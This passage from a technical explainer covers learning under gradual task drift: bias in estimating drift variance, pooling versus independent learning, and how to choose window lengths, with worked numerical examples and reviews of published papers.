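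The difference between two sample averages contains the true difference and two independent sampling errors. For a random walk, its expected square is therefore

E[ (τ̂ⱼ₊ₜ − τ̂ⱼ)² ] = t·d + 2s.

The plot is a straight line with slope d and intercept 2s. Sampling noise affects only the intercept, so it can't be mistaken for drift. In the threshold example, the expected values at distances 1, 10 and 100 are 0.201, 0.210 and 0.300. A steady trend with the same value at distance 1 would give 0.300 at distance 10 and 10.2 at distance 100, while interchangeable tasks would give 0.201 at every distance. The plot would also level off for a mean-reverting series and show a yearly dip for a seasonal one.

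The intercept is also useful because it can be compared with a separate estimate of s from the examples within each task. If the delayed share is close to 0.40 and the 300 flights in each task are independent, the intercept should be 0.0016. If the flights come in groups of five that are always delayed together, each task contains only 60 independent observations, and the intercept is 0.008. A high intercept can also come from conditions that affect only one task, such as a stormy afternoon. In both cases, a learner that calculates s as the variance of the measurement divided by n gives too much weight to each sample.

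The plot needs many tasks. In the threshold example, the drift contributes as much as the noise only at a distance of 200. With 1,000 tasks, the average squared difference at distance 1 has a standard error of 0.011, eleven times d, so the curve looks flat over short distances. The slope between distances 1 and 100 is much more precise, with a standard error of about 0.0004. But the pairs at distance 100 overlap heavily, so neighbouring points on the curve tend to err in the same direction, and a smooth curve can still be misleading. A single large jump also raises the whole right-hand side of the plot. If tasks differ in size, one should subtract the two sampling variances from each squared difference before averaging.

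### The bias in the published estimate of d

The method of Álvarez and colleagues needs a value of d for every component and task. They estimate it from the squared differences between consecutive sample averages near task j:

d̂ⱼ = (1/W) · [ sum of (τ̂ᵢ − τ̂ᵢ₋₁)² over the W nearest steps ].

Their experiments use W = 2, so each estimate comes from three sample averages. They want to estimate the squared change in the true averages, but the formula does not subtract the sampling noise.

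Álvarez and colleagues do not calculate the expected value of this estimate, but it follows from their own model in a few lines. The difference between consecutive sample averages is

τ̂ⱼ − τ̂ⱼ₋₁ = wⱼ + vⱼ − vⱼ₋₁,

where wⱼ is the true change. The three terms are uncorrelated and have mean zero, so the products between them vanish on average when the difference is squared. What remains is

E[ (τ̂ⱼ − τ̂ⱼ₋₁)² ] = d + sⱼ + sⱼ₋₁.

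The estimate is too high by the sum of the two tasks' sampling variances. In the threshold example, its expected value is 0.001 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.201, which is 201 times the true value. The next table shows how the bias depends on the number of examples.

| Balanced examples per task | True d | Expected value of the estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.201 | 201 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 21 |
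| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 1.2 |

The bias is worst for small samples, where help from neighbouring tasks would be most valuable. Overestimating d makes the method rely too little on those tasks. The method's error bounds still hold, because they require only that the value used for d is not far below the true value.

A larger W makes the estimate steadier by averaging more squared differences, but it doesn't remove the bias, because each squared difference has the same excess. Álvarez and colleagues report that classification error hardly changes between W = 2, 4 and 6. With ten examples per task, for example, it is 13% for all three values on Yearbook, and 34%, 32% and 33% on DomainNet, a collection of vehicle images that become less realistic from task to task. These results show that the method tolerates random error in d, but they can't show whether it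 tolerates the bias, because the bias is present in all three settings.

The experiments would be free of the bias if the code that produced them subtracts the noise, but the formula in the paper does not show whether it does. The research group's software does separate the two sources of variation elsewhere. MachineLearningBCAM's *Source code for MRCpy.amrc* implements an earlier method for concept drift. Its function for tracking the averages returns two noise variances, Q and R, and keeps the quantities needed to update them. In the filtering literature, Q usually stands for the variance of the true changes and R for that of the measurement errors. The 2025 paper also uses a more elaborate model that tracks the rate of change. For that model, it estimates the variance of the changes with a recursive method designed for filters.

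### Three ways to correct it

The simplest correction takes the squared difference between each pair of neighbouring tasks and subtracts estimates of both sampling variances, each obtained by dividing the sample variance of the measurement by n. The result has the right expected value if the variance used matches the way the sample was collected. In the threshold example the samples are balanced, so the relevant variance is the within-class variance, which is 1. The overall variance of the input is 2, because the class means are one unit either side of the midpoint. Using the overall variance instead would subtract 2/n for each task, giving 0.201 − 0.4 = −0.199.

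Even with the right variance, individual estimates can be negative. With W = 2 in the threshold example, the corrected estimate has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.22, and it is negative nearly two thirds of the time. Replacing negative values with zero raises the average estimate to about 0.08, bringing back part of the bias, because only the positive errors remain. Subtraction therefore needs more than 120,000 consecutive differences to make the standard error as small as d.

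A second approach estimates d from the covariances of the differences and doesn't need a separate value for s. Let gⱼ = τ̂ⱼ − τ̂ⱼ₋₁. Consecutive differences share one sampling error, which enters gⱼ with a plus sign and gⱼ₊₁ with a minus sign. If s is the same for all tasks, then

Var(gⱼ) = d + 2s,  Cov(gⱼ, gⱼ₊₁) = −s.

Adding twice the covariance to the variance gives d, which is 0.201 − 0.2 = 0.001 in the threshold example. The result is essentially the slope of the squared-difference plot between distances 1 and 2.

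These covariances also test for momentum better than the partial autocorrelation at lag 2 does. Differences two or more places apart share no sampling error, so their covariance is zero for a random walk with noise. If the true changes have momentum, this covariance is usually positive. For example, if consecutive changes have correlation r and changes two steps apart have correlation r², then Cov(gⱼ, gⱼ₊₂) = r²·d. The correlation between consecutive differences is less informative. In the threshold example it is −0.498, almost the same as the −½ that interchangeable tasks give.

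Maximum likelihood estimation uses the whole sequence at once. It assumes that the changes and the sampling errors are normally distributed, and then looks for the values of d and s that make the observed averages most probable. For each candidate pair of values, a recursive filter predicts every sample average from the earlier ones and calculates the variance Fⱼ of the prediction error eⱼ. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

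−½ · [ sum over j of ( ln Fⱼ + eⱼ²/Fⱼ ) ].

If the candidate d is too small, the filter follows the series too slowly, and its errors are larger than the predicted variances Fⱼ imply. If d is too large, the predicted variances are too large for the errors.

The methods differ greatly in precision. The table gives their standard errors for 1,000 tasks of the threshold example when the changes are normally distributed and, for the subtraction method, s is known.

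| Estimate of d from 1,000 tasks | Expected value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared difference, uncorrected | 0.201 | 0.011 |
| The same, minus both sampling variances | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Variance plus twice the covariance of differences | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Slope of squared difference, distances 1 to 100 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Maximum likelihood | about 0.001 | 0.0003 |

Likelihood estimation reaches a standard error of 0.001 with about 80 tasks. Methods that compare only neighbouring tasks discard most of the information about d, because slow drift is almost invisible between neighbours but accumulates over many tasks, while sampling noise does not.

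Estimating d over longer stretches requires stronger assumptions. The likelihood calculation assumes that d is constant and that the walk has no trend, so a steady trend or a single jump will produce a large estimate of d. In a short sequence, the likelihood estimate can be exactly zero even though the tasks drift. The local estimate of Álvarez and colleagues was meant to follow changes in d over time, which a single value for the whole sequence cannot do. But three sample averages with ten examples each are too few to separate drift from noise with any formula. One compromise is to estimate d by likelihood over moderately long stretches. Another is to assume that d is the same multiple of s for a group of similar components and estimate that multiple from all of them together.

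### Distances between whole distributions

Feature averages summarise a task by a limited set of numbers. A learner could instead try to measure the difference between two whole distributions. Total variation distance compares the probabilities of all events, and Mazzetto and Upfal's discrepancy compares the errors of all classifiers in a set. Such measures suit theoretical guarantees because they cover changes that poorly chosen features would miss. Álvarez and colleagues object that the earlier guarantees for evolving tasks depend on distances that "cannot be computed in practice".

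Total variation distance is hard to estimate because the two distributions are known only through samples. If the inputs are continuous, two samples from the same distribution almost certainly have no point in common. The event "the input is one of the points in the first sample" then has a frequency of 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second, so the total variation distance between the samples is 1, the largest possible value, even though the tasks are identical. A usable estimate needs additional assumptions, such as smooth probability densities, and these are hard to justify when inputs have hundreds of dimensions.

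Comparing the tasks only on a set of classifiers helps, because the classifiers in a simple set can't single out individual points. But the learner still has to find the classifier whose error differs most between the tasks. This is easy for thresholds on a line but can require a lot of computation for flexible classifiers in many dimensions. Sampling noise also biases the estimate again. In the threshold example, a typical step of the midpoint changes the error of any threshold by at most 0.006. With ten examples per task, the sample errors of a single threshold at the midpoint typically differ by 0.16 between two identical tasks. Searching over all thresholds for the largest difference increases this excess, and there is no correction as simple as subtracting 2s.

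## What is lost by learning each task alone or by pooling all tasks

A learner can use measurements of drift to decide which samples to use for each task, but two simple policies don't need them. In independent per-task learning, also called single-task learning, the learner trains each task's classifier on that task's sample alone. In pooling, also called joint learning, the learner trains one classifier on the samples of all the tasks, as if they came from one distribution. Each policy is right for some sequences, but both lose accuracy when tasks drift gradually, and in simple cases one can calculate how much.

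### The argument against both extremes

The argument has four premises:

1. A classifier's error exceeds the best possible error for two reasons: the training sample is small, or it comes from a different distribution from the task's own.
2. Independent learning uses only examples from the right distribution, but it has very few of them when n is small.
3. Pooling gives the largest possible sample, but most of the examples come from other distributions, and in a long drifting sequence many of those are far from the current one.
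4. Under gradual drift, the nearest tasks have almost the same distribution as the current task, so their examples enlarge the sample a great deal and distort it only slightly.

A learner who uses the nearby tasks and ignores the distant ones should therefore do better than either extreme.

The conclusion fails if n is large, because a task with plenty of examples has little sampling error left to remove. It also fails if drift is fast, because even the nearest tasks then have noticeably different distributions. The simplest case shows where the limit lies. Suppose a learner averages the current task's sample average with the previous one, giving them equal weight. This halves the sampling variance from s to s/2. But the result misses half of the latest change, which adds d/4 to the expected squared error. The average helps only if

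s/2 + d/4 < s, which means d < 2s.

Since s is the feature's variance divided by n, either a large n or a large d can make this condition fail. In the threshold example, 2s is 0.2, which is 200 times d. Averaging equally with the previous task would do harm only if tasks had more than 2,000 examples each, or if typical steps were more than 0.45 instead of 0.032. Beyond that point, a smaller weight on the previous sample would still help slightly, but the benefit soon becomes negligible. Likewise, when s is far below the sum of d and the error carried over from the previous task, the method of Álvarez and colleagues gives almost the same estimate as independent learning.

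### How much each extreme loses in the threshold example

In the threshold example, a classifier whose threshold misses the midpoint by δ makes more errors on one class and fewer on the other, and its total error rises above the minimum of 15.9%:

error = ½·[ Φ(−1 + δ) + Φ(−1 − δ) ] ≈ 0.159 + 0.121·δ².

The terms proportional to δ cancel, so the loss grows with the square of the miss and small misses add very little error. The expected excess error is 0.121 times the mean squared error of the threshold. Independent learning with ten examples has a mean squared error of 0.1, which adds 1.2 percentage points to the error rate.

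Now suppose the learner pools the latest k tasks, including the current one, by averaging their sample midpoints equally. The sampling errors are independent, so their contribution falls to s/k. The contribution from drift depends on how much of each step the average misses. The latest step affects only the current task, so it is missing from k−1 of the k midpoints. The step before it is missing from k−2 of them, and so on. The steps are uncorrelated, so their squares add up:

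E[δ²] = s/k + d·(1² + 2² + … + (k−1)²)/k² = s/k + d·(k−1)(2k−1)/(6k).

Lanzillota and colleagues derive the same drift term for model weights that follow a random walk. For large k, this term is close to d·k/3. The next table gives both contributions for s = 0.1 and d = 0.001, with exact error probabilities for normally distributed steps.

| Tasks averaged | Squared error from sampling | Squared error from drift | Total | Error probability |
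|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (learning alone) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 17.0% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 16.3% |
| 300 | 0.0003 | 0.0995 | 0.0998 | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 19.3% |

Averaging 100 tasks cuts the excess error from 1.2 points to 0.4, and almost all of the remainder comes from drift. Pooling becomes worse than learning alone at about 300 tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the squared error is 0.33 and the exact excess error is 3.5 points. The approximation gives about 4 because it overstates the effect of large misses. A shorter average of recent tasks would have a lower excess error than any row of the table.

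These figures are for the last task in the sequence, which is the relevant one for forecasting. Pooling does better when every task needs a classifier, because a task in the middle has neighbours on both sides, and their differences from it partly cancel. The drift term for the middle task is about d·k/12, a quarter of the value for the last task. The average over all tasks is about d·k/6, so pooling matches independent learning at about 600 tasks instead of 300.

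Independent and pooled learning can also have the same average loss but differ in how long their errors persist. Independent learning makes a new error in each task, unrelated to the last, so a threshold that is too high this month may well be too low next month. A pooled threshold lags behind the drifting midpoint and can stay wrong in the same direction for dozens of tasks. An airline would probably tolerate errors that change sign more easily than delay forecasts that are too optimistic for a whole year.

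### The same comparison with other kinds of change

The break-even point of 300 tasks assumes that the midpoint follows a random walk. If the midpoint instead rises by 0.032 at every task, the pooled average lags behind the current midpoint by half the length of the sequence, and pooling is worse than learning alone from the 21st task on. With 100 tasks, the pooled threshold is 1.6 units too low and the error is about 36%.

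Pooling also recovers slowly from a jump. Suppose the midpoint stays still for 100 tasks and then jumps by one unit. Independent learning adjusts at once, with its usual loss of 1.2 points. The pooled threshold starts almost a full unit from the new midpoint and is still half a unit away after another 100 tasks. Pooling takes more than 200 tasks after the jump to match independent learning again, even if the midpoint never moves a second time.

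When tasks are interchangeable, the number of tasks does not affect whether pooling is better than learning alone. If the true averages have variance V across tasks, pooling k of them gives an expected squared error of V·(1 − 1/k) + s/k. For any k above 1, this is less than s, the error of learning alone, exactly when V is less than s. In the threshold example, interchangeable tasks with the same difference between neighbours have V = 0.0005, which is well below s, so pooling has a much lower error, and that error falls further as the sequence grows.

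Seasonal tasks behave similarly over several full years. Suppose the share of delayed flights follows a yearly cycle between 35% and 45%. The pooled estimate settles at 40%, and its mean squared error over the months is 0.00125. An estimate from one month's n flights has a sampling variance of about 0.24/n. With 300 flights this is 0.0008, so estimating each month separately is more accurate. With fewer than about 190 flights a month, pooling the whole year is more accurate, even though it ignores the season.

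### Independent and joint training with equal computation

The learner in the threshold example only computes an average, but a neural network learns through thousands of small updates, so it can be short of training time as well as examples. Lanzillota and colleagues compare independent and joint training when training time is limited. Their independent learner resets the network to random weights at the start of each task and trains only on that task. Their joint learner keeps its weights and trains on a mixture of the current task and all earlier ones.

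Both learners make the same number of updates per task and use the same number of examples in each update, so every old example the joint learner trains on takes the place of a new one. In the paper's mathematical model, the joint learner draws from each task in proportion to its length. During the last of ten equally long tasks, only a tenth of its training examples come from the current task. The comparison leaves out the memory and time that only the joint learner needs to store and retrieve old examples.

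The score is the average error on the current task over all the steps of training, so a learner's early mistakes count even if it reaches a good classifier late in the task. Performance on old tasks doesn't count, so the score suits flight forecasting better than keeping a portrait archive searchable.

This score allows an exact split of the difference between the two learners. Let T be the amount by which a learner's error exceeds its final level, averaged over the steps of the task. It measures slow learning. Let I be the final error of the joint model minus that of the independent model, with both measured after training has converged. Then

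gain from joint training = (T_independent − T_joint) − I.

The paper's terms for T and I are "transient error" and "instability". Joint training usually starts closer to a good classifier, which makes its T smaller. But its final model is a compromise between tasks, which can make I positive.

In a long task, the head start matters less. Let C be the total cost of slow learning, summed over the steps instead of averaged. If training converges, C grows more slowly than the number of steps N, while the total cost of a worse final model grows in proportion to N. When I is positive, there is therefore a critical task duration beyond which joint training does worse than independent training:

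N* = (C_independent − C_joint) / I.

For example, suppose slow learning causes 300 expected errors in total for the independent learner and 50 for the joint learner, with one prediction per step. If the joint model's final error is higher by I = 0.05, the critical duration is (300 − 50)/0.05 = 5,000 steps. When I is zero or negative, the formula gives no critical duration, and joint training may never fall behind.

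### What joint training gained and lost on images and robots

The experiments include CLEAR, a collection of photographs from 2004 to 2014 in 100 categories. Lanzillota and colleagues divide it into ten yearly tasks, so the data change gradually from one task to the next. With 3,000 training steps per task, independent training has an average accuracy of 0.465 and joint training 0.681, a gain of 0.216. They then repeat the experiment with longer tasks. The last two columns of the table split the gain according to the formula above. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding and measurement error.

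| Steps per task | Independent accuracy | Joint accuracy | Reported gain | Part from faster learning | Part from final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.465 | 0.681 | 0.216 | 0.148 | 0.066 |
| 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.713 | 0.151 | 0.132 | 0.011 |
| 9,000 | 0.610 | 0.720 | 0.11 | 0.109 | 0.003 |
| 12,000 | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.0006 |

When training per task is four times longer, the gain falls to 0.10 (though the two accuracies in that row differ by 0.091). Almost none of this gain comes from a better final model, since the estimated difference in final accuracy is 0.0006, with an uncertainty of the same size. The joint learner averages higher because it makes fewer mistakes while the independent learner is catching up.

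Even joint training's apparent advantage in final accuracy at 3,000 steps comes mostly from learning faster. Lanzillota and colleagues found that the independent learner's error was still falling at the end of every task at every duration, so the comparison underestimated the accuracy it could reach. Joint training kept an advantage about a tenth as large in error on the training examples. They attribute this remaining advantage to a better starting point for training.

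The paper describes the gain on CLEAR as falling in proportion to 1/N, but its measured values fall more slowly, closer to 1/√N. A fourfold increase in steps would reduce 0.216 to 0.054 under 1/N and to 0.108 under 1/√N. One likely reason for the slower fall is that the experimenters gradually shrink the updates over each task, so in a longer task the updates stay large for longer and the network settles later. The critical duration doesn't depend on the 1/N rule, since it requires only that the total penalty from slow learning grows more slowly than N.

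The CLEAR result is limited evidence that training on old examples helps, because the joint learner also keeps its weights from task to task. Much of its gain might come from not restarting at random weights every year. A fairer test would include a learner that keeps its weights but trains only on the current task. The paper analyses this variant mathematically but leaves the experiment on real images to future work.

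CLEAR is also a weak test of the small-sample argument, because each task has about 109,000 images. An improvement from having more distinct examples would show up in the test error but not in the training error, and none was found. In the threshold example, by contrast, the whole benefit of neighbouring tasks comes from having more examples.

Joint training did worse than independent training on a sequence of five unrelated image classification tasks covering cars, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets. Its average accuracy was 0.430, against 0.470 for independent training, a gap of 0.040. The estimated loss in final accuracy is only 0.017. Slower learning probably accounts for much of the rest, because a joint learner that has reached the pets must still use part of each update for cars and textures. The paper isolates this effect in a simulation where successive tasks use entirely separate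 inputs. The joint learner's final models are no worse there, but when the tasks differ greatly it still does worse overall because it learns each new set of inputs too slowly.

The largest loss was in robotics. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, such as closing a drawer or pushing an object, independent training had an average success rate of 0.514 and joint training 0.274, even though the joint learner collected more experience in each round. Success rates varied widely, with standard deviations above 0.3 for both learners.

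Training on these tasks in pairs often helped only one of the two. Drawer closing improved with almost any partner task, whereas pushing got worse with most. Distances such as D(t) are the same in both directions, so they cannot predict these one-sided benefits.

On the photographs, joint training still helped at the longest task duration, and on the other two collections it already hurt at the shortest. No collection showed a switch from helping to hurting as tasks grew longer, so the evidence for a critical duration in real data is indirect.

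### Changed inputs and changed labels

Pooling reduces accuracy more when the tasks' labels conflict than when only their inputs differ. Lanzillota and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. In one set of sequences, the pixels in a central patch are scrambled differently for each task. Even when the patch covered the whole image, pooling reduced final accuracy by only 0.001, well within the measurement error. In another set, some of the training images in each task have wrong labels. Pooling reduced final accuracy by 0.014 with 10% of the labels changed, 0.047 with 30% and 0.137 with 50%.

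A flexible network can learn several arrangements of pixels at once because it can tell them apart, but it cannot give one image two different labels. For the same reason, pooling should do less harm to faces sorted by age, where the input shows roughly how old the person is, than to flights whose chance of delay depends on unrecorded weather. The label experiment is an imperfect model of concept shift because the true relation between input and label never changes. The test images keep their correct labels in every task, so the test measures how well a learner recovers from bad training labels.

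Joint training may also have a benefit that a split between sampling error and drift leaves out. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) finds that joint training is more accurate than an ensemble of separately trained models, even though the ensemble forgets nothing. The paper attributes the difference to features that serve several tasks, which a network learns only when it is trained on the tasks together. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, joint training also produced features that were more useful for a further task, telling odd digits from even ones. The number of examples alone doesn't explain this gain, because the separate models had the same examples between them. If the gain also occurs with drifting tasks, training one network on neighbouring samples would work better than combining separately trained classifiers.

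### Critical duration when the best weights follow a random walk

The experiments do not vary drift on its own, but the mathematical model does. Lanzillota and colleagues consider linear regression in which the best weights take an independent random step at each task. Let σ² be the expected squared length of a step, summed over all the weights, and suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The joint learner's final weights are the average of the best weights so far. At task k, this average is about k·σ²/3 away from the current best weights in squared distance. The loss is half the squared distance, so

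I ≈ k·σ²/6.

This leaves out a small extra term for the noise that comes from mixing tasks in training.

The independent learner starts every task from the same initial weights, while the best weights drift further and further from them. After many tasks, the squared distance between the two is about k·σ². The extra loss from slow learning, averaged over N steps, is then about γ·k·σ²/(4ηN), where η is the learning rate and γ is the fraction of the initial squared distance that training removes by the end of the task.

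Both costs grow in proportion to k and σ², which therefore cancel when the costs are set equal. What remains is

N* = 3γ/(2η).

With a learning rate of 0.1, the critical duration is about 14 steps. It depends on how fast the learner trains but not on how fast the tasks drift. The calculation assumes a very long sequence. In shorter sequences, joint training stays better up to a longer task duration, because the independent learner's random starting weights add an error that doesn't grow with k. Simulations with 50 tasks agreed closely with the full formula, which includes this error.

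The speed of drift does not matter here because the independent learner always restarts from the same point. Faster drift makes the joint average more outdated, but it also moves the new best weights further from that point. In the threshold example, drift does not hurt the independent learner, because an average of ten examples is equally accurate wherever the midpoint has gone. Doubling d therefore halves the number of tasks at which pooling stops being worthwhile. A network that starts each task from its previous weights avoids most of the error that grows with distance from a fixed starting point, because the best weights have moved only one step since the last task.

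The loss from joint training also depends on the network. One comparison used two ways of scaling the weights and updates of the same network, both of which let it represent exactly the same functions. The estimated loss in the final model was several orders of magnitude higher with one scaling than with the other. Measuring drift in the data is therefore not enough to determine how much a neural network will lose by pooling.

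### A window between the two extremes

Lanzillota and colleagues use the same model to test a compromise, which they call the Window algorithm. At each task, it starts from its previous weights and trains on an equal mixture of the latest W tasks. With W = 1 it trains only on the current task, and as W grows it becomes the joint learner.

The best W depends on how the squared distance between tasks grows. If the distance stays bounded, as for interchangeable tasks, a longer window is always better. If the best weights move at constant velocity, the best window is a single task. For a random walk, the best window lies in between, because the costs have the form

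cost(W) = a·W + b/W.

The first term is the final error, which is larger for a longer window because the average lags further behind the current task. The second term accounts for catching up when the average moves, which happens when a new task enters the window and an old one leaves. The average moves less if the window is long. The total is smallest at a window length of W* = √(b/a).

In simulations, the best window, W*, was calculated from the known drift and learning rate. It was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 at 10 steps, 2 at 100 and 1 at 1,000. The Window algorithm matched or beat independent and joint training at every duration. At one step it performed practically the same as joint training, so the window made a difference mainly at the intermediate durations.

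The paper's simple rule is that W* shrinks like 1/√N, but these values shrink faster. Starting from 173 tasks at one step, the rule would predict 55 at 10 steps and 17 at 100. The full formula accounts for training that is unfinished when a task ends, which leaves more catching up to do in the next one. This extra catching up is large for very short tasks and disappears for long ones, so the best window falls almost in proportion to 1/N at first.

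The paper presents the algorithm as a proof of concept, untested on real images. The algorithm needs a known rate of drift relative to the input scale in each direction, and the paper acknowledges that a fixed window becomes unsuitable if the pattern of drift changes.

Their formula also doesn't apply directly to small samples. It assumes that every update uses fresh examples, so the only reason to include old tasks is to reduce how far the weights must move. Both terms being minimized come from drift, and when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, the amount of drift cancels out of W*. In the threshold example, old tasks are included to reduce sampling error, which doesn't shrink when drift slows, so the best window gets longer as drift slows.

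## Choosing how many past tasks to use

A window gives equal weight to the most recent tasks and ignores the rest. If the window is meant to reduce sampling error, its best length depends on how fast the tasks drift and how their changes accumulate.

### The trade-off under bounded drift

Suppose each step brings one example and a drift of at most Δ, and the learner picks, from a class with Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension v, the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the latest r examples. A classifier's error rate in the window can differ from its current error probability for two reasons. Sampling noise contributes about √(v/r). Drift contributes at most rΔ, because even the oldest example is fewer than r steps away. The total is

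√(v/r) + rΔ.

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. They are equal when

r = (v/Δ²)^(1/3), and each term is then (vΔ)^(1/3).

These formulas omit constant factors. Mazzetto and Upfal credit Long with completing the proof that a learner can achieve this rate, and note that no method can improve on it in the worst case.

With v = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the window is about 4,600 examples long and each error term is 0.046. The sum of the terms is smallest at 2,900 examples, where it is 0.088 instead of 0.093, so the precise length matters little. Because of the cube root, drift must be a thousand times slower to make the error ten times smaller.

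The rate is better if some classifier in the class is perfect at every step, even if a different one is perfect each time. A classifier with error probability ε gets r examples in a row right with probability (1 − ε)^r, or about e^(−εr). One whose error is well above v/r will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in the window. The sampling term therefore shrinks to v/r, and the trade-off becomes

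v/r + rΔ, with r = (v/Δ)^(1/2) and each term equal to (vΔ)^(1/2).

For the same v and Δ, the window is 1,000 examples long and each term is 0.01. The expected number of examples in the window whose labels contradict the currently perfect classifier is at most about five, because an example from i steps back does so with probability at most iΔ. The learner should therefore choose the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes in the window, rather than require one that makes none.

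### Label noise and computing time

Real labels are rarely perfect. Ma and colleagues study an intermediate case, known as Massart noise, in which chance flips each label with a probability that can depend on the input but never exceeds a limit η below one half. They prove that the best possible excess error still scales with the square root of the drift:

(vΔ/(1 − 2η))^(1/2), apart from logarithmic factors.

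With η = 1/3 and the earlier values of v and Δ, this is 0.017. Bounded noise has little effect because similar classifiers can be compared accurately. If two classifiers disagree on a fraction ε of inputs, only those inputs affect the comparison, so the noise in the difference between their sample errors is about √(ε/r) instead of 1/√r.

Reaching this optimum requires finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes, which can take exponential time. Ma and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers. It assumes that every input has length 1 and lies at least a margin γ from the true boundary. The algorithm splits the data into blocks of about Δ^(−2/3) examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. In the first half of each block, it adjusts the classifier's weights after every example. It then tests all the resulting classifiers on the second half and uses the best one throughout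 the next block.

With blocks of length W, the adjustments leave an error of about 1/(γ√W), and drift adds about WΔ/γ. Choosing W to balance the two gives an error of about Δ^(1/3)/γ, which again depends on the cube root of Δ. This error is added to η, the upper limit on the noise. If most labels are much less noisy than η allows, η can be well above the best achievable error. When the noise is the same for all inputs, a version of the algorithm comes within about Δ^(1/3)/γ of the best achievable error.

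The paper also gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve excess error well below Δ^(1/3). It constructs two situations. In one, the true label is always positive. In the other, a boundary with an unknown direction moves in during the last steps, and a slowly growing share of the true labels turns negative. In both, about a third of the labels are flipped at random. A learner with error that low could tell the two situations apart, but Ma and colleagues prove that no test based on a low-degree polynomial of the data can.

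Such polynomials capture many known efficient algorithms, though not provably all of them. The upper and lower bounds also match only in their dependence on Δ. As the margin γ shrinks, the upper bound grows like 1/γ and the lower bound only like γ^(−1/6). For Δ = 0.00001, the square root is 0.003 and the cube root is 0.022, so requiring fast computation makes the bound about seven times larger, before the other factors. Without label noise, an adapted version of the algorithm achieves the square root, so requiring fast computation doesn't worsen the dependence on Δ.

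### Windows made of whole tasks

If each task has n examples and Δ limits the change per task, a window of m tasks contains nm examples and spans m steps of drift. The general trade-off becomes

√(v/(nm)) + mΔ, with m = (v/(nΔ²))^(1/3) and each term equal to (vΔ/n)^(1/3).

Suppose v = 10 and Δ = 0.0001 per task. With 10 examples per task, the best window is about 460 tasks and each error term is 0.046. With 1,000 examples per task, the best window is 100 tasks and each term is 0.01. The window shrinks as tasks get larger, and once n exceeds v/Δ² the formula gives a window shorter than one task, so the learner should use only the current task. If a perfect classifier always exists, the corresponding window is (v/(nΔ))^(1/2) tasks.

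These formulas are cautious. In the threshold example with steps of fixed size, Δ is 0.013. With v = 1 and n = 10, the formula gives a window of about eight tasks and error terms of 11 percentage points each. The actual excess error with that window is about 0.2 points, and it would be only 0.3 points even if every step went in the same direction. Most of the gap therefore comes from the sampling term, which must hold for every possible distribution, including ones far harder than two normal classes.

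### The best window for a random walk

For a random walk, the earlier formula for the average of m tasks can be rearranged as

E[(threshold error)²] = (s + d/6)/m + d·m/3 − d/2.

Its minimum is at m = √(3s/d + ½), or about √(3s/d). In the threshold example, this gives a window of 17 tasks and a squared error of 0.011. The classifier's error probability is 16.0%, about one percentage point lower than with independent learning. Independent learning would need 90 examples per task to do as well, so the window's effective sample size is 90, although it contains 170 examples.

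The next table compares this random walk with a steady trend whose steps have the same size.

| Tasks in the window | Squared error, random walk | Squared error, steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 17 | 0.011 | 0.070 |
| 35 | 0.014 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 2.5 |

With a trend, the best window is only six tasks, and its length again follows a cube root, roughly (2s/d)^(1/3).

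When the tasks drift as a random walk, the best window is 35 tasks, and doubling or halving it raises the squared error by only about 30%. When the drift has a trend, the same window gives almost three times the squared error of learning each task alone. A learner who suspects a trend should therefore prefer a shorter window.

A flight forecaster has no examples from the month it is predicting, so the window has to end with the previous task. The forecast therefore misses one more step of drift, which adds exactly d to the squared error but doesn't change the best window length.

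### Finding the window when the drift is unknown

All these formulas need a value for the drift. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* that overestimating the drift leads a learner to use too little data, while underestimating it leads the learner to use outdated data. In the threshold example, the uncorrected estimate of d, 0.201 instead of 0.001, would shorten the calculated best window from 17 tasks to one, and the learner would lose all the benefit of neighbouring tasks.

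Mazzetto and Upfal avoid estimating the drift. Their algorithm, which works with one example per step, only checks whether a longer window is still safe:

1. Start with a window of r = 1 example.
2. For every classifier in the class, compare its error rate on the latest r examples with its error rate on the latest 2r. Find the largest difference.
3. If this difference is at most 4S(r), double r and return to step 2. S(r) is an allowance for sampling noise that shrinks roughly like 1/√r.
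4. If the difference is larger, or fewer than 2r examples exist, stop and train on the latest r.

Doubling the window from r to 2r examples reduces the sampling error by a known amount. By the triangle inequality, it increases the drift error by at most the difference between the average distributions of the two windows. The algorithm can estimate that difference because each window has at least r examples, even though only one comes from the current distribution. If the observed difference exceeds 4S(r), sampling noise can account for at most 2S(r) of it, so the true difference exceeds 2S(r). Some distribution in the longer window must then differ from the current one by more than S(r), which means that drift in that window is no longer negligible.

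Checking every classifier in Step 2 is impractical because a class can contain infinitely many. For two labels, Mazzetto and Upfal reduce the step to one ordinary training problem. The learner flips the labels of the newer r examples, keeps those of the older r, and finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the combined set. If nothing has changed, a classifier that does well on the older half does badly on the flipped half, so the average error stays near one half. If the relation between input and label has reversed, one classifier can fit both halves. The largest difference is one half minus the minimum average error. This reduction requires that, for every classifier in the class, the class also contains the one that gives the opposite labels.

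Let D(r) now stand for the largest discrepancy between the current distribution and any of the latest r. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the excess error is at most a constant times

the minimum over r of [ √(v/r) + D(r) ],

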